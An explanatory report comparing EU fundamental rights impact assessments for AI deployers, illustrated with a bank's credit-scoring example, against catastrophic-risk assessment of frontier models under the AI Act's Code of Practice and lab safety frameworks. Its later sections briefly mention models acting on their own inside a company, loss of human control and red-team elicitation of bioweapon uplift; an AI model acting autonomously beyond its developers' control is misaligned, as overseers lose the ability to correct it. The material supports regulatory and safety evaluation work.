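# What counts as evidence of AI risk: fundamental-rights assessment and catastrophic-risk assessment compared

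## What are the two kinds of assessment, and who must carry them out?

Two different kinds of AI risk assessment have entered the law since 2024. In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an organisation works out, before it starts using an AI system, how that use may affect the rights of the people subject to it. A catastrophic-risk assessment covers an AI model, regardless of how the model is later used. The developer works out whether the model could contribute to an event of extreme scale, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control over AI. Only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, need a catastrophic-risk assessment.

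Suppose a bank wants software that scores loan applicants. The bank knows roughly who will apply, where in its lending process it will use the score, and what happens to someone with a low one. Its staff can use past lending decisions to check whether the software gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, and so to an ethnic minority. Now suppose a laboratory has trained a new frontier model. It does not know who will use the model, or for what. Its staff try to find out whether the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, or could break into a well-defended network. The event they worry about has never happened, so they have no past cases to search, and they test the model and argue from the results. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, calls the laboratory a provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the bank a deployer,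 which uses one in its own work.

The two kinds of assessment rest on different views of what regulation is for. In the rights-based view, an AI system should be judged by whether it infringes particular people's rights, regardless of the total good and harm it does. In the catastrophe-based view, regulators' first priority should be to prevent rare events of extreme scale, including unprecedented ones. A person can hold both views, but they lead to different answers when a regulator has to decide what to look for and how much evidence is enough.

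### Rights, interferences and proportionality

A fundamental right is an entitlement that a person holds under the highest rank of law, so it overrides ordinary statutes and officials' orders. The EU lists these rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human dignity, life, private life, the protection of personal data, non-discrimination and a fair trial. An interference is any measure that limits the exercise of such a right, and it becomes a violation only if it cannot be justified in law. Collecting or storing personal data already limits the right to data protection, according to a guide from the EU's privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2020). So the bank interferes with its applicants' rights as soon as it enters their details into the software, even if it later lends to all of them.

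The terms of justification are in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*. Two conditions come first: the interference must have a basis in law, and it must respect the essence of the right. After them comes the proportionality test, which has four steps:

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must be suited to that aim, which is to say it must actually help.
3. It must be necessary, so that no milder measure would do the job as well.
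4. It must not cost more, in lost rights, than it achieves.

(*Preserving the Essence of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* sets out a reading of the same provision as six separate conditions, which comes to the same list.)

The Court of Justice of the EU applied the test in 2014 to a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content. *Limits on Limitations* (Lenaerts, 2019), which the Court's President wrote in a personal capacity, explains the reasoning. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and keeping the records was suited to it because investigators found them useful. The directive failed on necessity because it covered every person and every means of communication without distinction, and lacked clear and precise rules on how far the interference could go. In a Spanish case from 2018, the Court weighed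 the interference against its aim. Police wanted the names and addresses of people whose SIM cards had been activated in a stolen phone. The Court held that only fighting serious crime can justify a serious interference. But this interference was not serious, since a name and address reveal little about a person's private life, so fighting crime in general was enough to justify it.

The condition about essence differs in that it involves no weighing. In the *Schrems* case of 2015, the Court struck down a decision on data transfers to the United States, where public authorities had general access to the content of electronic communications. That access compromised the essence of the right to private life, and in Lenaerts's reading no ground could have justified it, including national security. Lenaerts adds that some rights, such as the prohibition of torture, consist entirely of essence and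 allow no limitation. The European Court of Human Rights, however, has at times treated essence as part of the proportionality test, which makes the core of a right look more like a very weighty consideration than an absolute limit.

Preventing a catastrophe would easily pass the first step of the test. EDPS (2025) notes that Article 52(1) follows an older clause in the European Convention on Human Rights. That clause lists national security, public safety and the protection of health among the permitted reasons for interfering with private life. Arguments about catastrophic risk therefore tend to concern the later steps, where somebody has to show that the measure would help and that no milder measure would.

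Both judges and legislators use the test. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies it by following the test's usual order. The ban protects the rights of others, it covers only realistic depictions, and providers whose systems have another purpose need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

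A FRIA requires less than a proportionality judgment. The bank has to describe the likely harms and say what it will do about them. The Act's list of what a FRIA must contain does not include the four steps of the proportionality test, and nothing in the list obliges the bank to abandon a system that would fail them. A court would apply that test later, if an applicant complained. Lenaerts points out that some Charter rights, including non-discrimination, bind private parties directly.

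### Burden, standard and harm unit

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a bank's test data contain too few women over sixty to show whether its software treats them fairly. If the bank bears the burden, it cannot use the software on them yet, but if the applicants bear it, the bank can go on using the software until one of them proves discrimination.

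The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim. It is separate from the burden of proof. A laboratory might have to show that its model is safe but be able to do so with a few days of testing, if the standard is low.

The harm unit is what an assessment counts as one harm, which may be one infringement of a person's rights, one death, or one event above a size threshold. The choice of unit determines what an assessment can detect. Software that wrongly refuses one applicant in 200 will do 500 harms over 100,000 applications if the unit is a person, but none if the unit is a mass-casualty event. A model with a small chance of helping to start a pandemic can count as a risk under the mass-casualty unit but shows no harm under the per-person unit, because nobody can yet name anyone whose rights it has infringed.

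### Where rights assessment came from

Companies began assessing their effects on human rights well before anyone proposed doing so for AI. The practice comes mainly from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They call on businesses to find out what harm their activities do to people's rights and to deal with it. The human rights impact assessment grew out of these principles. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) cites assessments of the Bisha mine in Eritrea and the Kayelekera mine. The method suits mines well because they stay in one place and assessors can talk to the people who live nearby.

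The FRIA's other source is data protection law. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law of 2016, requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. This brought into the law the practices of organisations assessing themselves and doing so in advance, and the FRIA keeps both.

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Mantelero credits the European Parliament with adding it to a draft that mentioned fundamental rights but did too little to build them into its model of risk. The resulting compromise puts the FRIA in what is essentially a product safety law. Such laws rely on the idea of acceptable risk, under which a certain number of bad outcomes is tolerable in return for the product's benefits. That idea fits poorly with rights,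 since the person whose right gives way is seldom the person who benefits. Mantelero also calls the design of methods for identifying and assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act, because there was little experience with human rights assessment of AI when the Act passed.

### Where catastrophic-risk assessment came from

The other kind of assessment comes from safety engineering, in industries where one failure can kill hundreds. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every British platform submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe in its setting. Regulations made this compulsory from 1992. The reasoning was that the operator knows the platform better than any inspector, so the operator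 should make the argument and the inspector should look for flaws in it.

AI laboratories began adopting parts of this in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger set safeguards once a model reaches them or the developer can no longer rule out that it has. Developers check this with model evaluations, which test what the model can do. The laboratories had no record comparable to the decades of data that oil engineers have on how often valves fail. As long as the frameworks were voluntary, each company could also rewrite its own thresholds.

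Legislators then made assessment a duty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires a yearly audit by an independent party, which the other two laws do not. All three laws cover only developers and harms above a set size.

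### Who assesses what, and for whom

In the EU both assessments are duties under a single law, and this allows a direct comparison.

| | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Catastrophic-risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 27 | Article 55 |
| Who assesses | Certain deployers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Object | One use of a high-risk system | The model, across its possible uses |
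| When | Before first use, with updates if the facts change | Before release, then continuously |
| Who receives the result | The national market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duty applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires a FRIA from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, for most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk. It also requires one from anyone, public or private, who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, which includes the bank. An ordinary private firm that uses software to sort job applicants' CVs does not have to do a FRIA, even though the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives such software as an example of high-risk AI. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are also exempt, even when a public body uses them.

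The bank depends a good deal on the provider. It must take account of the information the provider supplies, and in similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Article 27 does not require the bank to show the applicants anything. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get the documents through the authority if their mandate requires it.

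A laboratory's duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* equates with the most advanced or impactful models. The provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation before the model first goes on the market and continuous assessment afterwards. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain, including trade secrets. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that sets out these duties in detail. Providers that have not signed must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance.

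Both columns of the table concern fundamental rights. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale, harming health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside nuclear incidents and loss of control. The laboratory must therefore also consider rights, but at scale rather than for a particular applicant.

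### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

FRIA duties under the AI Act were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first version, which tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards; the final version sets fixed dates. The European Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

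For the bank, the new date is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The official reason for the delay is that both the standards and the national authorities that would apply them were late. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under the European Union's amended transitional rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its scoring software unchanged may not have to carry out a FRIA for years. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

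None of this affected frontier models. Their providers have had to assess systemic risk since 2 August 2025, though for the first year the Commission could talk to them but not punish them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

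In December 2026, a laboratory can already be fined for a poor assessment, but banks do not yet have to produce an assessment under Article 27. The template they will use is still a draft. The AI Office published it on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and is looking for deployers to test it on their own systems. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

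## How is a fundamental rights impact assessment carried out?

Article 27 of the AI Act lists what a finished fundamental rights impact assessment must contain but gives no method for producing it. Under the EU AI Act, a bank that wants to score loan applicants with AI has to describe:

1. the process in which it will use the software, in line with the purpose the provider intended;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
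3. the kinds of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms these people risk, taking account of what the provider has disclosed;
5. how humans will oversee the software;
6. what the bank will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and its handling of complaints.

The fourth item is the difficult one, since a bank could answer it with one vague sentence about bias or with months of statistical work. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has proposed a method for answering it properly, which several European bodies have taken up. He set it out in the 2024 article on the FRIA's origins. A longer guide, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), adapts the method for scientists who apply for EU research money. The European Commission's research directorate published the guide, though a legal notice at the front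 states that it is not official EU guidance.

The method starts with planning, scoping and identifying risks. The assessor then rates the risk to each right, chooses measures to reduce it, rates it again, and revisits the assessment when something changes.

### Scoping

The assessor begins by asking whether the task needs AI. Suppose the bank already has a scorecard of a dozen items, such as income and missed payments, that any loan officer can read and explain. If the new software predicts defaults only slightly better, the bank may have no good reason to take on the extra risk, and the assessment can end there. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en Xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, includes a similar opening question about whether less intrusive methods would give the same results. Article 27 does not include this question. The question is more useful before the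 bank buys the software, because afterwards the bank has little incentive to answer that it doesn't need it.

Next, the bank works out whom the software will affect. This includes applicants, but a refusal may also harm guarantors and other members of an applicant's household. The assessor then goes through the rights in the EU Charter and picks out those at stake. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), an annex to the 2026 guide gives examples of AI's effects under 35 articles of the Charter, and lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. The bank would probably choose non-discrimination, data protection and consumer protection.

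### Four ratings for each right

For each of these rights, the assessor rates four variables as low, medium, high or very high.

| Variable | What the assessor rates | Evidence the bank could use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is to occur | Error rates by group, complaints, comparable past cases |
| Exposure | How much of the affected population it could reach | Numbers of applicants by age, sex and postcode |
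| Gravity | How bad it would be for the people it reached | Case law, consultation with people who have been refused loans |
| Effort | How hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects | Outcomes of appeals, time taken to correct a credit file, consultation |

Probability and exposure combine into the likelihood of harm to that right, and gravity and effort combine into its severity. Likelihood and severity then combine into an overall impact, again rated from low to very high. Each combination uses a matrix, a grid that fixes in advance the result for each pair of ratings.

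The scale is ordinal, which means it ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them. "High" is worse than "medium", but not by a defined amount, so ordinary arithmetic on the levels isn't valid. Suppose an assessor numbered the levels 1 to 4 and multiplied likelihood by severity. A very likely but trivial harm would score 4 × 1 = 4, and a harm rated medium on both would tie with it at 2 × 2 = 4. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, the first harm would score 8 and the second 4. With 1, 3, 4 and 5, the first would score 5 and the second 9. The comparison between the two harms changes each time, even though the levels stay in the same order.

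A matrix still requires this judgment, because someone has to decide what goes in each cell, but it lets readers see the judgment and object to it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and so is the matrix, which the bank uses for all three combinations.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
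| **High** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

The bank starts with non-discrimination. It runs the software on the files of 20,000 past borrowers who repaid in full, to see how many the software would have refused. Of these borrowers, 2,000 live in postcodes where many residents belong to an ethnic minority. The software would have refused 240 of them (12 percent) and 900 of the other 18,000 (5 percent). So a reliable borrower in the minority postcodes is 2.4 times as likely to be refused as one elsewhere.

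These figures may understate the problem. The files cover only people the bank lent money to, and nobody knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If loan officers were stricter with applicants from those postcodes, the ones who got loans were unusually strong candidates, and the software still refused 12 percent of them.

Comparable cases are useful because the bank's own records are limited. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a credit company whose scoring had counted an applicant's sex, first language and place of residence against him. The company had relied on statistics about groups rather than his own income and payment history. A bank whose software works similarly should treat the ruling as evidence that the harm is realistic. The bank rates probability as high, and it rates exposure as very high because everyone who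 applies from those postcodes faces the higher refusal rate. In the matrix, these ratings give a very high likelihood.

The bank rates gravity as high after talking to people it has refused and learning that some lost the deposit on a home. Case law also supports a high rating. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the bank can't treat the score as mere background information. The bank rates effort as medium, since a refused applicant can appeal or try another lender, though this takes time and money. Severity is therefore medium, and the overall impact on non-discrimination is high.

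To reduce the risk, the bank retrains the software without postcodes and repeats the test. The refusal rate in the minority postcodes falls from 12 to 7 percent, while the rate elsewhere stays at 5. Some of the gap remains because other data, such as an applicant's employer, still partly reveal where people live. The bank lowers probability to medium and leaves exposure at very high, which gives a high likelihood. It also sets up a quick appeal to a loan officer who can overturn the software's decision, which reduces effort to low. The recalculated impact, called the residual risk, is medium.

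The appeal did not change the result, because high gravity gives medium severity whether effort is medium or low. The final rating therefore doesn't reflect a change that would matter a lot to a refused applicant. This will happen often with only four levels, so the written reasons for the ratings matter more than the ratings.

The bank gives data protection its own four ratings. Likelihood is very high because the software reads a year of every applicant's bank transactions. But the bank judges the harm minor and easy to reverse, so the impact is medium. The bank reports this result next to the one for non-discrimination and does not average the two.

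Once the software is in use, the bank has to update the assessment if any of the six items changes. Extending the software from car loans to mortgages, for instance, would change the process, the people affected and the seriousness of a refusal. A careful bank would also repeat the test by postcode every few months, because a change in the economy can alter the error rates even if the software stays the same.

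### The available templates and tools

The bank can choose among several tools, which differ mainly in how much they reduce to a score.

| Tool | Written for | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office draft template (2026) | Deployers covered by Article 27 | Questions in the order of Article 27 |
| Catalan tool (2026) | Any organisation assessing an AI system | Four ratings per right, repeated after mitigation |
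| ECNL and Danish Institute guide (2025) | Mainly public authorities | Five phases and a questionnaire |
| Dutch assessment (2021) | Public bodies | Guided discussion, including a proportionality test |
| Canadian assessment (2019) | Federal departments | Scored questionnaire with a single total |

Only the first will be compulsory for the bank. According to the European Commission, the draft template comes with an explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The final version will also be available as an automated online form. Because the template follows the structure of Article 27, a deployer that wants to rate risks systematically can use Mantelero's method to prepare its answers.

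The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has turned that method into free desktop software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a program that takes the user through six steps, from a description of the system to the residual risk, and produces a report in PDF or Word. The program runs entirely on the user's computer. APDCAT warns that "the results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization", so the program can't verify that a rating of "low" is honest.

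*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, puts more weight on process. It divides the work into five phases and warns against treating the assessment as a checklist. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* says the guide is useful to outside groups, which can compare it with the assessment an authority produces.

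The Dutch and Canadian models are older than the AI Act and are at opposite ends of the range of methods. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch one for the country's interior ministry. A team of lawyers, data specialists and managers discusses open questions about the algorithm's purpose, data and use, and then about rights, without giving a score. The last part follows the proportionality test, including whether a milder measure would do, so a team could conclude that it should drop the project. In the Canadian model, each answer to a questionnaire carries points, and the total puts the system at one of four impact levels. A higher level brings stricter duties, such as outside review or a final decision by a human. Good safeguards can reduce the total by 15 percent. The levels make systems easy to compare, but the total combines effects on rights, health and the economy, so a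 reader who sees only the level can't tell which of them produced it.

A bank must often carry out a data protection impact assessment as well, and the two overlap. As amended, Article 27 of the EU AI Act lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but it could also draw attention away from the other rights. Rijo quotes the 2026 guide's warning that working through data protection categories "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for other rights. In the 64-page combined template by DPD en Xarxa, only the last five pages are specific to fundamental rights, though the opening pages, which describe the project, serve both assessments.

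Much of this guidance comes from a few connected people and institutions. Mantelero wrote the 2026 guide and led the working group behind the Catalan model. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which helped draft the AI Office's template, invited Mantelero to an expert meeting in October 2024, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence for the method than agreement among independent teams would be.

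### What organisations do today

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how organisations assess their AI systems in practice. It draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and outside experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. One system estimated whether a theft report to the police was false, and another rated prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending. The researchers also held focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public.

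None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk, and some also tested for bias. They often overlooked the rights most relevant to their work. No one in education mentioned the right to education, and no one in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

FRA also found a general lack of evidence about which mitigation measures work, which makes residual risk hard to calculate. The bank, for example, would have been guessing when it lowered its probability rating if it had not repeated its test after removing the postcodes. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, although people tend to accept what a computer suggests. One interviewee whose organisation uses AI to help assess social insurance claims conceded that perhaps "one just presses the button".

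The study is small and relies on what people told the interviewers. It took place before the duty applied or any official template existed, so it shows where organisations started from rather than how well the FRIA works. It also included no banks or insurers, which are used to modelling risk and may do better. Interviewees knew more about discrimination than those in FRA's 2020 report, though FRA adds that this did not always lead to better assessments.

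### Would two assessors reach the same score?

A rating is of little use to a regulator if it depends on who produced it. To check this, two teams should separately rate the same system using the same evidence, then compare their ratings. Two teams choosing at random among four levels would agree a quarter of the time, so the test has to show agreement well above that.

The pilots so far were not designed to test whether separate teams would rate the same case similarly, so they don't show that the method is reliable. In an entry for an international privacy award, APDCAT (2025) describes its model as "developed and tested" within the Catalan network, with four use cases. These cases show that organisations can complete the procedure on real systems. Mantelero reports positive feedback from workshops, but no comparison of independent ratings.

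The AI Office's own trial is also unlikely to show whether different teams would assess the same system in the same way. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and the European Commission plans for each participant to apply the draft template to one of its own systems. This will show which questions people find confusing. The Office could also measure agreement between teams, with little extra work, by having a second team assess some of the same systems.

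The closest evidence comes from FRA's interviews, in which people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether the Act would class it as high-risk. This isn't reassuring, because classifying a system is simpler than rating four variables. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because existing safeguards had removed every risk. Neither reason is in the Act's definition. Training would correct such mistakes, so the disagreement may shrink once guidance is available.

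Training would not remove all disagreement between assessors, as the bank's case shows. The bank rated exposure as very high because it took applicants from the minority postcodes as the affected population. A second assessor, using the same data and the same matrix, might take all applicants instead. Only one in ten lives in those postcodes, so exposure would be low, likelihood would fall from very high to medium, and the overall impact would start at medium rather than high. A template could prevent this disagreement by defining the affected population for each right. Gravity is harder to standardise, because how bad it is to be refused a loan depends on the person, and reasonable assessors will differ.

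Defenders of the method can reply that judges also disagree about how serious an interference is, and nobody concludes that courts should stop weighing it. This reply is convincing only if someone outside the organisation can check the reasons for each rating. Judges give public reasons and face appeals, whereas a deployer sends its ratings to a regulator, and Article 27 does not require anyone to publish them.

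### Box-ticking, self-assessment and hidden harms

Consumer and human rights organisations worry that deployers will fill in the form and change nothing. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. In a companion policy brief, CECU (2025) wants assessments that can halt a deployment, that involve the people affected and that are made public. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), adds that assessors should have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who has it.

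A longer form would not necessarily help. According to Rijo, the Polytechnic University of Turin concluded from the Catalan cases that the procedure works better without long checklists. People also disagree about whose judgment should count. The Polytechnic University of Turin reports that Mantelero stressed the importance of expert assessment at the Agency's expert meeting. CECU, by contrast, wants affected people to have real influence over the decision. The two approaches can be combined to some extent, because experts and affected people notice different things. A statistician can find the gap between 12 and 5 percent, which no applicant could see, but it was the refused applicants who knew about the lost deposits.

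Self-assessment raises a different problem, because the organisation that wants to use the system also judges its risks. Providers can even decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". FRA calls this exception a filter and fears that providers will apply it too broadly, which would also exempt their customers from the FRIA. The filter can't exempt credit scoring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The argument for self-assessment is that the deployer knows its own process best and is the only one who can change it before anyone is harmed. FRA accepts this but concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money, staff and expertise. It also reports that some data protection authorities already struggle with their current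 duties.

The hardest harms to assess are those the victims can't see. An applicant who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but not that a similar applicant in another postcode got one. Someone whose burglary report is marked as probably false may never learn that software was involved. Such people don't complain, so a bank that takes a low number of complaints as proof that harm is unlikely will rate the probability too low. The duty to describe how it handles complaints doesn't solve this, since a complaints procedure helps only people who know they have something to complain about.

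Testing by group is the best answer, because it can reveal a pattern that no single person could notice. Under Article 77 of the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can in some situations ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system, so outsiders can look for the pattern too. But group tests need data on the groups. The bank used postcodes because it doesn't record ethnicity, and postcodes misclassify anyone who belongs to the minority but lives elsewhere. In a small group, a few more or fewer refusals can also change the error rate a lot.

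## How is a catastrophic-risk assessment carried out?

Because there are no past catastrophes to study, a laboratory has to gather evidence from experiments, expert opinion and argument. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) follows the Code's order almost step by step, although following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory has complied with the AI Act.

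### The Code's sequence

The work breaks down into eight steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The laboratory lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It adds four that the Code makes compulsory, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons.
2. **Build scenarios.** For each risk, it describes how the model could lead to the harm.
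3. **Gather model-independent information.** This includes past incidents, research literature, forecasts and interviews with experts or the public.
4. **Evaluate the model.** It tests what the model can do and what it tends to do.
5. **Model and estimate the risk.** It traces the path from the model to the harm, then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
6. **Compare the result with acceptance criteria.** The laboratory writes these criteria itself and must leave a safety margin.
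7. **Mitigate.** If the risk is not acceptable, the laboratory adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.
8. **Monitor.** After release it keeps looking for signs that its judgment was wrong.

A laboratory must finish the first seven steps before release. During development it also runs quicker tests at points it has set in advance, for example after using a certain amount of computing power. It sends the AI Office a report on each model and normally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

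The fifth step can resemble a bank's FRIA, since the Code accepts a rating such as "moderate" or a matrix of probability and impact. But a bad rating does not oblige the bank to stop, whereas a signatory may release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The signatory still has some discretion, because the Code does not fix the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable and each signatory has to justify its own.

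### Capability thresholds

For the compulsory risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, called capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

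OpenAI uses two general levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a capability as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The earlier deadline makes sense because a very capable model can do damage before release if someone steals it or if it acts on its own inside the company. OpenAI has since concluded that it cannot rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

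Thresholds are useful because the laboratory decides what it will do before it has a finished model and a launch date. The idea also has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which staff at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed, recommends setting thresholds in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

### Elicitation and the quality of tests

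A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. They may have worded the task badly or given the model too little time, or the model may have refused because its developer trained it to. Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that the test measures the most the model can do. Testers give the model tools and more computing time, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. They may also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

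The Code requires laboratories to put in at least as much skill at elicitation as the attackers in their own scenarios would have. If a scenario involves a professional hacking team, a few simple questions won't do. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and sets three standards for the results:

| Standard | What it requires | How a laboratory might show it |
|---|---|---|
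| Internal validity | The result is accurate in the test setting | Large samples, repeated runs, no test answers in the training data |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real conditions |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Independent repetition, or handing data and code to the AI Office |

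Article 27 sets no comparable standards for the evidence in a FRIA. External validity is the hardest of the three to achieve, because nobody can check a test of bioweapons ability against a series of real attacks.

### Biological misuse, from scenario to decision

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 follows this sequence, with scenarios based on the two thresholds. In the CB-1 scenario, people with ordinary science degrees try to produce a known weapon. In the CB-2 scenario, a well-funded team with recent PhDs tries to develop a new one, which would normally require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

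Anthropic began with automated tests, which are cheap and easy to repeat. The model scored more than twice the experts' average on a set of virology questions with images. It also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on two long planning tasks. Another test gave mixed results, and Anthropic plans to retire it because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a real laboratory.

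The company then turned to expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. They scored uplift, which is how much the model adds to what people could do without it. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for the insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), but the third gave it a 0. As with a FRIA, the result depends heavily on who does the rating.

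A defensive exercise gave more worrying results. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, although the task here was to stop a disease rather than to make one.

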